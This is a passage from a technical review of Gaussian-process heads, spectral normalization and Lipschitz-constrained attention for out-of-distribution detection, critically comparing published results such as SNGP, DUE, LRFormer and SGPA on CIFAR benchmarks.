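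The 2020 paper reports more mixed results for the head alone. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the head raised AUPR from 0.781 to 0.976 on house numbers and from 0.835 to 0.887 on CIFAR-100, but calibration error rose slightly, from 0.023 to 0.029. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the head left detection almost unchanged, with AUPR going from 0.882 to 0.876 on house numbers and from 0.745 to 0.746 on CIFAR-10. Adding spectral normalization raised these two figures to 0.923 and 0.801. The two papers differ in training and in how they turn logits into probabilities and scores, so it's hard to say which difference matters.

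Other methods improved near-OOD detection as much as the GP head did, or more. AugMix, a data augmentation method that trains on randomly altered mixtures of each image, raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0.893 to 0.923. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks reached 0.914. Adding the GP head raised the AUROC by only another 0.004 with AugMix, to 0.927, and 0.006 with the ensemble, to 0.920.

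### Inducing points in feature space

A head can also use the sparse GP formulas from the start of the report, with learned inducing points in the space of final features. DUE (van Amersfoort et al., 2021) does this. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma et al., 2023) describes DUE as extending an earlier hybrid of a neural network and a GP by adding residual connections and spectral normalization to the network.

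DUE uses the kernel directly instead of approximating it with random features, so it avoids the ripples that random features introduce. Its variance returns to the prior value far from every inducing point, however much training data there is. With random features, more data can determine the fixed number of weights and drive the variance to zero even there. Like other sparse GPs, however, DUE treats familiar inputs as unfamiliar if no inducing point is near them. This is less of a risk in the final layer than inside attention, because a trained classifier has already grouped its inputs into roughly one cluster per class.

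In the one-dimensional test by Liu, Padhy and colleagues, the mean of a variational sparse GP did not return to zero away from the data and seemed to depend on where the inducing points were. Under the formula for the predictive mean, a zero-mean sparse GP must return to zero far enough from the inducing points, so these points may have drifted into regions without data, or the fitted length-scale may have been long. Liu, Padhy and colleagues also consider such heads too computationally demanding for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet. A variational head normally stores a mean and a covariance over the inducing points for each class, and training has to optimise all of them.

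### A separate Gaussian process for each class

Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, fit GPs to the features of a trained classifier without changing the classifier itself. They fit one GP per class, using only training examples of that class, to predict the network's unnormalised score for the class from a 32-dimensional feature vector. The method uses no OOD data at any stage.

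At test time, the network predicts a class, and that class's GP gives a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for the new input. The method averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences between this Gaussian and those of held-out examples from the same class. An input counts as OOD if the average exceeds a threshold, which can be set, for example, so that 95% of the held-out examples fall below it.

Here too, the divergence depends mostly on the mean. In an illustration by Chen, Sung and colleagues, familiar inputs have a mean of around 10, while the means of foreign inputs move towards zero, the prior mean. Suppose a familiar example has mean 10 and variance 0.1. A test input with variance 1 has a divergence of 3.3 from it if its mean is 10, and 503 if its mean is 0. The printed formula omits a factor of one half from its logarithm, so a test input with the same mean as the reference example but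 twice the variance gets a lower score than one that matches it exactly.

The paper proves that the method flags every input beyond a certain distance from the training features of the predicted class. The guarantee does not cover out-of-distribution inputs within that distance, which depends on the fitted length-scales. The network's scores vary little within a class, which tends to produce a long length-scale, so the Gaussian process's prediction returns to zero only farther from the training features.

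The experimental results are difficult to interpret. With MNIST digits as the training data and a threshold that accepts 95% of digits, the method detected 76% of clothing images and essentially all photographs and house numbers. With ten ImageNet classes as the training data, it detected between 18% and 51% of the images in six OOD sets, depending on the set. Each AUROC value reported for the method equals the average of the acceptance rate for in-distribution inputs and the detection rate for OOD inputs at a single threshold. For the clothing images, this is (0.9546 + 0.7556)/2 = 0.8551. The reported values therefore describe one yes-or-no decision rather than the ranking that AUROC normally measures.

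The baselines raise a bigger doubt. In the ImageNet test, the energy score has AUROCs between 0.02 and 0.09, which means it separates the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. Reversing its sign would give 0.91 to 0.98, far above the GP's 0.56 to 0.73. A sign error might explain this, and until someone resolves it, there is little reason to trust the GP's claimed advantage over the energy score. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the class averages, had a higher AUROC than the GP on all six sets, though it used OOD labels to set its threshold.

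### Reshaping the inducing distribution with a flow

In *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes* (AAAI 2026), Lin, Patane and colleagues start by showing a failure of the plain sparse GP. They added one to an 18-layer image network, trained the network on CIFAR-100 and plotted its OOD scores for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images. The scores for the two datasets overlapped heavily. They attribute the overlap to the Gaussian distribution over the inducing variables, which they consider too simple.

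Their method, FiD-GP, passes this Gaussian through a normalising flow, a chain of invertible transformations that can turn a simple distribution into a complicated one. The Gaussian process describes the network's weights rather than a function of its features. For each chosen layer, a small matrix of inducing weights, typically 128 by 128, represents the full weight matrix. The model draws a small matrix from the flow, derives the full weights from it with some Gaussian noise, and runs the network. FiD-GP can cover four convolutional layers or all of them, so it is not strictly a head.

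To compute the OOD score, the method multiplies each of a layer's features by the gradient of the loss with respect to that feature, treating the predicted class as the label. It then projects the result onto the subspace that the inducing weights span. The score is the length of the component outside that subspace, which should be small for familiar inputs. This score does not use the variance of the prediction.

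With this score, Lin and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.9% for CIFAR-100 against both CIFAR-10 and house numbers. BatchEnsemble, a form of ensemble that uses fewer computing resources, reached 83.4% and 91.1% respectively. SNGP scored 79.8% on the CIFAR pair in tests by Liu, Padhy and colleagues, and an ensemble of ten larger networks scored 81.4%. The two CIFAR datasets contain similar small photographs, so near-perfect separation is surprising and needs replication.

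The experiments also do not show that the flow is responsible. The tables do not report how the gradient-and-projection score performs on an ordinary network, so readers cannot tell whether the score alone is enough. In the published plot, the scores of both datasets lie between about 0.0599 and 0.0607, so a working threshold would have to fall within a range about 1% wide. This narrow range does not affect AUROC, but a small change in preprocessing or numerical precision could push every input to one side of the threshold.

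Lin and colleagues claim in their abstract that detection is theoretically guaranteed. The theorem requires a certain margin to exceed twice the approximation error, which they concede they cannot prove because the OOD data are unknown during training. They rely instead on measured values of about 0.15 for the margin and 0.06 for twice the error. The definition of the margin does not distinguish familiar inputs from OOD ones, so the conclusion also requires the assumption that almost nothing of a familiar input lies outside the subspace.

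### What a head can see, and what it costs

In SNGP and the per-class method, each training example enters the variance formula through its features, so a low variance means that the training set contained something with similar features. In exact and random-feature GP attention, the variance depends on how the tokens of a single input compare with each other. The final layer's variance is therefore more relevant to detecting unfamiliar inputs.

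But a head receives only one vector per input, and feature collapse in the earlier layers can map a foreign input close to the training data. The head also cannot identify which part of an input is strange, and it may miss a small strange part. Suppose the network averages 64 token vectors into its final features and one token moves by 8 length-scales. The average moves by only 0.125 length-scales. With a single training example at the original position and a noise variance of 0.1, an exact GP's variance rises from 0.09 to 0.10. A layer such as SGPA, which measures each token's distance from fixed global keys, could give that token a variance near the prior value.

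Adding the per-class GPs to a trained model requires no retraining. With ten classes of 5,000 examples each, fitting ten exact GPs takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to fit one GP to all 50,000, because the work grows with the cube of the number of examples. An SNGP head can also be added to a frozen network by fitting the output weights on the cosine features and making one more pass to compute the covariance. This omits spectral normalization, which is applied during training. The network's features may also need rescaling first, since vectors with hundreds of entries can lie many length-scales apart. DUE and FiD-GP train the GP together with the network.

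SNGP is much faster than an ensemble at prediction time. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Liu, Lin and colleagues, an image took 3.9 milliseconds with the ordinary network, 5.6 with the GP head alone, 6.3 with full SNGP and 38 with an ensemble of ten. Memory can matter more when there are many classes. One 1,024-by-1,024 covariance matrix takes 4 megabytes, so the thousand classes of ImageNet would need about 4 gigabytes unless they share a matrix. FiD-GP halves the number of stored parameters when it covers all layers, but on CIFAR-100 that version needs 11.8 billion operations, compared with 1.1 billion for the ordinary network. Its OOD score also requires a backward pass.

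## Whether a deep network preserves the distances the method needs

A Gaussian process head compares feature vectors, so it can give an unfamiliar input a high variance only if the earlier layers give that input features far from those of the training data. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because it trains the network to separate the known classes, and a network can often do that while discarding whatever makes a new input unusual. The usual remedy is to limit how much each layer can shrink or stretch distances. This approach has some support in convolutional image networks, but the theory behind it mostly fails for transformers.

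### Feature collapse

Suppose each input has two coordinates, $(a,b)$. One class lies around $(2,0)$ and the other around $(-2,0)$, so $b$ is close to zero throughout the training data. A network can classify perfectly by keeping $a$ and discarding $b$. The input $(2,10)$ is far from all the training data, but this network maps it to 2, the same feature as a typical member of the first class.

The table shows a GP head's output for this input, given one training example at $(2,0)$, a length-scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1.

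| Features the network keeps | Distance from the training example | GP variance |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ only | 0 | 0.09 |
| $a$ and $0.1b$ | 1 | 0.67 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 10 | 1.00 |

The first row shows feature collapse. Two very different inputs have the same features, so a better kernel or more inducing points would not help.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, the paper that introduced DUE, show the same effect in a trained network. They took two round clusters of points as the classes and passed a grid of unrelated points through the network. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an empty region landed on top of one of the classes.

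### Deep kernels and the marginal likelihood

Training the network and the GP together might seem to solve the problem. A deep kernel applies an ordinary kernel to learned features, and training usually maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability that the GP assigns to the training outputs after averaging over all functions. For $N$ outputs $y$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, its logarithm is, up to a constant,

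$$-\tfrac12\log|K+\sigma^2I|-\tfrac12\,y^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y .$$

The first term penalizes complexity and is smallest when the kernel treats the data points as highly correlated. The second term rewards a good fit. An illustrative case has two training examples, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1.

| Kernel value between the two examples | Objective if $y=(1,1)$ | Objective if $y=(1,-1)$ |
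|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.26 | −8.36 |

The training objective thus favors similar features for examples with the same output and penalizes them for examples with different outputs. It has no term for inputs outside the training set. If the network makes the features of a class similar by discarding variation along some direction, out-of-distribution inputs that differ from the class only in that direction will also get nearly the same features.

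In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) prove that if the kernel has a learnable amplitude, the fit term equals $-N/2$ at the optimum whatever the features are. The features then affect the objective only through the complexity penalty, which a flexible network can reduce by correlating all the data, including points that should stay apart. van Amersfoort and colleagues use the same argument to explain feature collapse.

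Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), all four of whom helped introduce the method, reply in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that the best amplitude depends on the features and the outputs, so substituting it into the penalty brings back a fit term. They add that an enormous length-scale could also shrink an ordinary kernel's penalty, yet fitted GPs do not turn into straight lines. The two-example table supports them here, since correlating examples with opposite outputs worsens the fit far more than it reduces the penalty. But their reply does not remove the incentive to merge examples with equal outputs, which is the one that matters for OOD detection.

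On a one-dimensional regression task with 200 points, Ober and colleagues found that a deep kernel gave a jagged fit, worse than that of the same network trained on squared error. On CIFAR-10, they compared a deep kernel trained jointly with its network against one whose pretrained network stayed frozen. Raising the batch size from 100 to 500 images worsened the joint model's average test log-likelihood from −1.13 to −1.45 but improved the frozen model's from −1.14 to −1.07. They conclude that deep kernels often work because the randomness of small batches limits overfitting.

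Wilson and colleagues accept that results depend on the training procedure, and list freezing a pretrained network as one option. Ober and colleagues had some success with sampling the network's weights instead of fitting a single value for each. This raised the deep kernel's test log-likelihood from −4.74 to 0.42 for predicting ages from photographs of faces, but only from −1.13 to −1.11 on CIFAR-10.

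These experiments measure overfitting on familiar data, not OOD detection. They are most relevant to DUE and SGPA, which maximise a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. SNGP uses the ordinary classification loss, so it avoids this incentive, but an ordinary classifier can still discard the coordinate $b$.

### The two-sided Lipschitz condition

A feature map $h$ cannot collapse if it satisfies

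$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ and some constants $0<L_1\le L_2$. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart. The upper bound keeps the map smooth, so that a trivial change to a familiar input does not send its features far from the training data. A function that satisfies the upper bound is Lipschitz, and the smallest possible $L_2$ is its Lipschitz constant. A function that satisfies both is bi-Lipschitz.

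Residual networks offer a simple way to get both bounds. A residual block computes $f(x)=x+g(x)$, where $g$ is a short stack of layers. Suppose $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ below 1. Then $g$ can cancel at most a fraction $L$ of the distance between two inputs, and can add at most the same fraction:

$$(1-L)\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\;\le\;(1+L)\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

If $L$ reaches 1, the lower bound is lost. The function $g(x)=-x$, for instance, makes the block output zero for every input.

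Spectral normalization controls $L$ by limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. After each training step, the method estimates this norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. If the norm exceeds a chosen coefficient $c$, the method scales the matrix down so that the norm equals $c$. Common activation functions such as the ReLU do not increase distances, so the product of the norms of the layers in $g$ is an upper bound on $L$.

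The bounds multiply from block to block, so the guarantee is weak in a deep network. With 12 blocks and $L=0.5$, the network may shrink a distance to as little as 0.0002 of its original size or stretch it by a factor of up to 130. With $L=0.9$, the lower bound falls to $10^{-12}$ of the original distance.

### What image networks actually satisfy

In practice, image classifiers do not have even this guarantee. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that no function from a larger number of dimensions to a smaller one can be bi-Lipschitz. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions and the feature vector in DUE has 640, so some pairs of images must end up arbitrarily close together relative to their original distance. The residual argument also needs $L$ below 1, but earlier work set the coefficient $c$ between 3 and 6 because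 smaller values hurt accuracy.

Batch normalization, which rescales each channel of a convolutional network, can also stretch distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that it can do so by a factor of up to about 12 in trained networks. SNGP applies spectral normalization only to the convolutions, while DUE also applies it to the batch normalization layers.

Toy demonstrations avoid the dimension problem. Liu, Padhy and colleagues illustrate SNGP on two interlocking half-moons of points. A network with a GP head alone remained confident far from the data, and adding spectral normalization corrected this. Unlike an image classifier, that network can preserve every distance, because it maps two input coordinates to 128 hidden units.

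Smith and colleagues offer a different explanation for the method's success on images. The layers that reduce an image's resolution remove fine detail but keep the coarse structure, so it may be enough for the residual blocks to preserve distances between blurred versions of the images. They proved that this holds under certain conditions, including $L$ below 1, and checked pairs of clothing images in trained networks. With a coefficient below 1, every pair satisfied the inequality behind the proof in all four blocks tested. With a coefficient of 6, 92% to 100% of pairs satisfied it, depending on the block.

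However, the networks trained without any spectral normalization did about as well, with 86% in one block and 100% in the other three. Coarse distances between natural images therefore seem to survive mostly without it. Smith and colleagues could still construct failures. Starting from one image, they took many small steps that barely changed its features and reached a distant image with nearly the same features.

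The 2020 SNGP paper gives the best evidence that the constraint matters. It compares CIFAR-100 classifiers trained with and without each component. Ye and colleagues reprint the AUPR values.

| Network | House numbers as OOD | CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| GP head only | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.923 | 0.801 |

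Spectral normalization and the GP head help only in combination, as the theory predicts, because the features must preserve distance and the head must measure it. The pattern is less clear for CIFAR-10 classifiers with house numbers as the OOD set, where spectral normalization alone raised AUPR from 0.781 to 0.974, about as much as the GP head alone did, and both together reached 0.990. In the 2022 tests by Liu, Padhy and colleagues, which used the top probability as the score, full SNGP had a slightly lower AUROC on this pair of datasets than the GP head alone.

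van Amersfoort and colleagues report a larger effect for deep kernels. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, one deep kernel had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint, no better than chance, and 0.959 with it. A second went from 0.876 to 0.958. But the unconstrained models used VGG-19, an older network without residual connections, and the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet. The comparison changes the architecture along with the normalization, so it cannot show how much either contributed.

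### Why attention is harder to control

A transformer block also adds its input to the output of its attention layer, so the residual argument would apply if attention had a Lipschitz constant below 1. But *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded.

A sequence of three tokens shows why. Let each token be a single number, with values $0$, $t$ and $-t$, and set all the learned weights to 1. The first token's dot product with every token is zero, so its attention weights are equal and its output is the average, zero. If the first token moves slightly above zero, its weight shifts towards the token at $t$, and the output changes at the rate

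$$\frac{2t^2}{3}+\frac13 .$$

The fraction $2t^2/3$ is the variance of the three tokens. The rate is 1 for $t=1$, 67 for $t=10$ and 6,667 for $t=100$. Attention switches more abruptly between the other tokens when they are further apart.

Later work refines this result but does not overturn it. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) bounds the constant for tokens in a region of limited size, and the bound depends on the region's diameter. Two recent overviews, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), collect sharper local bounds, but these still grow with the sequence length and the size of the input.

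Without a finite Lipschitz constant, the standard argument against collapse does not apply, though a transformer may still keep different inputs apart. It is easy to construct a layer that does collapse them. If the value matrix of an attention layer is minus the identity, the layer maps each token in a sequence of identical tokens to its negative, and adding the input back gives zero. Every uniform image would then get the same features. Changing how attention computes its weights would not prevent this, since the weights always sum to one.

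Kim and colleagues therefore propose L2 attention, which computes the weights from squared distances between queries and keys instead of dot products. They prove that it is Lipschitz if queries and keys share a projection, but not for arbitrary separate projections. For an invertible block, they also divide the layer's output by an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant $L$, which reduces $L$ to at most 1.

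In tests on predicting the next character of English text, switching to distances hardly affected the error, sharing the projection increased it slightly, and dividing by the bound clearly increased it. With six layers, the test loss was 1.021 for ordinary attention, 1.023 for L2 attention and 1.103 for the version divided by its bound. The divided version needed 16 layers to reach 1.029. It also trained stably at that depth with a fixed learning rate, whereas ordinary attention failed beyond 10 layers.

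SGPA also shares its projection and can use a kernel based on squared distance, but the proof does not apply to it because SGPA drops the softmax denominator. In plain kernel attention with length-scale 1 and two one-dimensional tokens at $x$ and $x+1$, moving the first token changes its output at a rate of $1+0.61(x+1)$, which grows without limit as $x$ grows.

### What layer normalization changes

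Layer normalization limits the size of the vectors that transformers feed into attention. It subtracts a vector's mean from each entry, divides by the standard deviation of the entries, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Many recent transformers do this just before each attention layer. A normalized vector with 768 entries has a length of at most about 28 before the learned scaling, so attention receives bounded inputs and has a finite Lipschitz constant on them.

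But a finite constant can still be very large, as Kim and colleagues stress. Layer normalization can stretch distances sharply because it divides by a standard deviation that may be close to zero. Implementations add a small number $\epsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ye and colleagues derive the bound $\epsilon^{-1/2}N\max_i|\gamma_i|$ for a vector of $N$ entries with learned scales $\gamma_i$. With 768 entries, scales of 1 and a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, the bound is about 243,000.

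Layer normalization also breaks the lower bound. Ignoring $\epsilon$, it maps the vectors $(1,3)$, $(10,30)$ and $(101,103)$ all to $(-1,1)$, discarding both the mean and the overall size. The skip connection still carries the original vector if the normalization is inside the residual branch, but this information is lost if the normalization comes after the addition or, as in many vision transformers, just before the final head. The method would then be unable to detect an unfamiliar input whose features differ from familiar ones only in size.

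### Lipschitz-regularized attention

Ye and colleagues designed the Lipschitz Regularized Transformer (LRFormer) specifically to make a transformer's uncertainty depend on distance. It replaces the dot product of query $q_i$ and key $k_j$ with

$$S_{ij}=-\alpha\,\frac{\lVert q_i-k_j\rVert^2}{\lVert Q\rVert_F\,\max_t\lVert x_t\rVert},$$

where $\lVert Q\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared query entries, $\max_t\lVert x_t\rVert$ is the length of the longest token vector, and $\alpha$ is a constant chosen by the user. A softmax turns each row of $S$ into weights, which multiply the values as usual. Without biases, doubling every token multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four and leaves the weights unchanged. This removes the sharp switching that large tokens cause in dot-product attention. The model can also have an SNGP-style GP head.

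Ye and colleagues state that the Lipschitz constant of the new attention is at most

$$\frac{6\alpha}{\lVert X\rVert_F}\cdot\frac{(\lVert W_Q\rVert_2+\lVert W_K\rVert_2)^2}{\lVert W_Q\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the spectral norm. This bound has several weaknesses:

- It grows without limit as the tokens shrink towards zero, so it is not one constant for all inputs.
- The last step of the proof replaces $\lVert Q\rVert_F$ in a denominator with $\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert W_Q\rVert_F$. Since $Q=XW_Q$, that product is at least as large as $\lVert Q\rVert_F$, so the step lowers the bound when it needs to raise it. If $W_Q$ maps the tokens nearly to zero, the true rate of change can exceed the stated limit.
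- The derivation covers the attention weights and not their product with the values.
- The bound for a whole layer multiplies the constants of two layer normalizations, which for vectors of 768 entries gives a factor of about 59 billion.

The more basic problem for OOD detection is that all this concerns the upper bound, while feature collapse is a failure of the lower bound. Ye and colleagues describe the attention as bi-Lipschitz but prove no lower bound for it. By the theorem of Smith and colleagues, the layer as a whole cannot have one, because it ends with a layer normalization that removes one dimension from every token. LRFormer may still preserve distances better than an ordinary transformer, but only experiments can show this.

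In the fairest of these, Ye and colleagues trained four transformers with six layers each and used house numbers as the OOD set.

| Model | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.755 | 85.9% | 0.783 | 63.0% |
| With DUE | 0.835 | 85.6% | did not converge | – |
| With SNGP | 0.828 | 85.4% | 0.813 | 63.0% |
| LRFormer | 0.850 | 85.3% | 0.842 | 64.0% |

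LRFormer detects house numbers much better than the ordinary transformer. On CIFAR-10, its lead over DUE and SNGP is smaller than the spread reported for its own result, about 0.05. Its lead over SNGP on CIFAR-100 is more convincing. Much of the gain over the ordinary transformer may come from the GP head. Ye and colleagues don't compare OOD results for the new attention with and without that head, so the attention's own contribution is unknown.

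The experiments isolate the attention mechanism's effect on calibration. On CIFAR-100, at about 85% accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.066 with dot products, 0.048 with L2 attention, 0.028 with a scaled cosine similarity and 0.018 with LRFormer's attention. The negative log-likelihoods, in the same order, were 0.580, 0.582, 0.626 and 0.538.

The main results are higher but harder to interpret. A 12-layer LRFormer trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUPR of 0.993 against house numbers and 0.911 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.990 and 0.905 for SNGP. When trained on CIFAR-100, it scored higher than SNGP on house numbers (0.955 to 0.923) but lower on the near-OOD CIFAR-10 images (0.777 to 0.801). Ye and colleagues copied the SNGP figures from the original SNGP paper, which used a convolutional network with nearly twice as many parameters.

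Pretraining may also have contributed. The main text rules out models pretrained on extra datasets, but the supplement lists ImageNet pretraining among the settings for reproducing the main results. In a separate test with the six-layer model, loading ImageNet weights raised LRFormer's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.850 to 0.913. This gain is nearly three times as large as the gain from replacing SNGP with LRFormer.

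The constant $\alpha$ controls the strength of the constraint, with smaller values giving smoother attention. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 56% for $\alpha=1$, 66% for 100, 64% for 500 and 62% for 1,000. The strong constraint at $\alpha=1$ lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points compared with $\alpha=100$. Ye and colleagues do not report how $\alpha$ affects OOD detection, which would have tested the theory more directly.

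### Does a stronger constraint give better uncertainty?

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) independently tested this question in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* for methods that need only one pass through the network. They altered test images with noise, blur and other corruptions, then used AUROC to measure how well higher uncertainty distinguished each method's wrong predictions from its right ones. Their AUROC results therefore concern robustness under shift, not OOD detection.

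Besides SNGP, the table includes DDU, which also uses spectral normalization but estimates uncertainty from the density of the training features around an input. MIR uses feature density too, but prevents collapse by training the network to reconstruct each input from its features. Monte Carlo dropout averages the outputs of several passes, each with random units switched off. The last column gives results, scored pixel by pixel, from a driving simulator in which the light and weather change.

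| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.744 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |

SNGP and DDU regularize their features in the same way, but SNGP beats the softmax entropy on both CIFAR sets, while DDU does far worse. The difference must come largely from how they compute the uncertainty. SNGP's score includes the class probabilities, so it rises near the border between classes, where errors are common. A pure feature density does not account for that border. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently outperforms the softmax entropy, but it was slightly behind in the driving test.

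They also varied the strength of the regularization on MNIST digits, rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees, and measured how the strength correlated with the quality of the uncertainty estimates. If preserving distance makes these methods work, the correlation should be clearly positive. It was 0.58 for SNGP, −0.30 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ, an earlier method that penalizes the network's gradients. MIR, which does not rely on a distance in the input space, had the highest correlation, 0.76.

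Defenders of the distance constraint can answer that it is meant for OOD detection, not error detection, and Postels and colleagues did find these methods competitive at OOD detection. But they report that the strength of the constraint did not correlate strongly with OOD detection performance either. A better reply is that the first layer of the network in the MNIST test reduces 784 pixels to 100 numbers, so no setting of the regularizer could have preserved all distances. The test therefore shows more about how the regularizer behaves in practice than about whether the theory is right.

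### Distance in pixels and difference in meaning

Postels and colleagues suspect that the underlying problem is the choice of distance. Spectral normalization works with Euclidean distance, which is a poor guide to what images show. Suppose adding ten white pixels turns a handwritten 3 into an 8. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the two images are $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ apart. Brightening all 784 pixels of the 3 by 0.15 moves it farther, by 4.2, but it is still a 3. A network that preserved these distances perfectly would place the brightened 3 farther from the original 3 than it would place the 8.

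Text has the same problem. "The film was good" and "the film was not good" differ by one token, while two paraphrases may share almost no tokens. Preserving distance between token embeddings would keep the paraphrases far apart and the two opposite sentences close together.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues anticipate this objection by defining distance awareness with a metric suited to the data, which for sentences should reflect similarity of meaning, not the number of edited tokens. The objection still applies to their method, because spectral normalization preserves whatever distance the layer's input already has and cannot supply such a metric. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also acknowledge that distance between raw images means little, which is why they put the GP on learned features.

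Classification and OOD detection have conflicting aims, because a classifier generalizes by discarding differences that do not matter to its task, such as brightness, while an OOD detector needs the differences that will matter for inputs no one has yet seen. A bi-Lipschitz constraint keeps some of every difference, relevant or not. Pretraining is another approach. A network that has learned from far more varied data may already separate images or sentences with different meanings, so that ordinary distance between its features is informative. LRFormer's large gain from ImageNet weights is consistent with this explanation, although better initial weights could have helped in other ways.

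## Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch

GP attention cannot directly reuse a pretrained model's weights, so the researchers who proposed these designs trained small transformers from scratch and compared different attention layers in otherwise similar networks. In the most detailed tests, SGPA usually detected OOD images slightly better than the same kernel attention without a GP. Monte Carlo dropout did about as well as SGPA, and an ensemble of ordinary networks did clearly better. Almost none of the tests used the GP variance itself as the OOD score.

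### How Chen and Li tested SGPA

Chen and Li trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation. They cut each image into 64 tokens of four by four pixels. The network had five layers of width 128 for CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, and six layers of width 256 in all other cases. SGPA used 32 global keys per head. It started from the weights of an ordinary network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and trained for another 500, while the other networks trained for 600.

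The OOD images came from the CIFAR dataset not used for training, from SVHN (photos of house numbers) and from mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. With two training sets, this gives six detection tasks. For each image, SGPA made ten random passes and averaged the class probabilities. The OOD score was the entropy of that average, not the variance inside the attention heads.

The baselines in the main comparison used the same kernel attention as SGPA, but without a GP in the attention layers. They included Monte Carlo dropout, SNGP, an ensemble and a last-layer Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the last layer's weights after ordinary training. Another baseline, mean-field variational inference, gives every weight an independent Gaussian.

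Chen and Li summarise the results as each method's average rank over the six tasks, where 1 is the best of eight. By AUROC, SGPA averaged 4.5, slightly behind the Laplace approximation (4.3) and ahead of SNGP (5.3), dropout (5.7) and plain kernel attention (6.2). The ordinary ensemble averaged 1.7 and an ensemble of SGPA networks 1.3. The table gives the AUROC values behind most of these ranks, plus those for softmax attention, which Chen and Li do not rank.

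| Training data | OOD data | Softmax | Kernel | Dropout | Laplace | SNGP | SGPA | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.689 | 0.721 | 0.743 | 0.723 | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.686 | 0.760 | 0.714 | 0.720 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | mini-ImageNet | 0.712 | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.786 | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.609 | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.685 |
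| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.624 | 0.673 | 0.605 | 0.673 | 0.676 | 0.645 | 0.739 |
| CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet | 0.651 | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.692 | 0.682 | 0.691 | 0.739 |
| Average | | 0.664 | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.710 | 0.699 | 0.705 | 0.754 |

The SGPA ensemble has a better average rank than the ordinary ensemble but a lower average AUROC (0.746 against 0.754), because ranks don't reflect the size of each difference. Its AUROC was higher on four tasks, by at most 0.012, and lower on the two house-number tasks, by 0.022 and 0.043.

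Compared with plain kernel attention, SGPA lowered AUROC on house numbers from 0.748 to 0.720 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.673 to 0.645 for CIFAR-100. It raised AUROC by between 0.018 and 0.036 on the other four tasks. A variance that grows with distance should have helped most on house numbers, because they look the least like CIFAR photographs.

Monte Carlo dropout moved AUROC in the same direction as SGPA on all six tasks. Like SGPA, it averages the predictions of ten noisy passes, but it has no kernel variance or global keys. The averaging may therefore explain much of SGPA's effect, whatever the source of the noise.

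The ensemble beat a single SGPA network on every task, and it need not take longer to train. One SGPA network takes roughly as long to train as four ordinary networks, based on the epoch times that Chen and Li report for CIFAR-10. SGPA is also slower than dropout at prediction, taking 0.99 seconds rather than 0.23 for ten passes over a batch of 200 images. The Laplace approximation needs no retraining and had a slightly higher average AUROC than SGPA.

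### Softmax attention, the missing baseline

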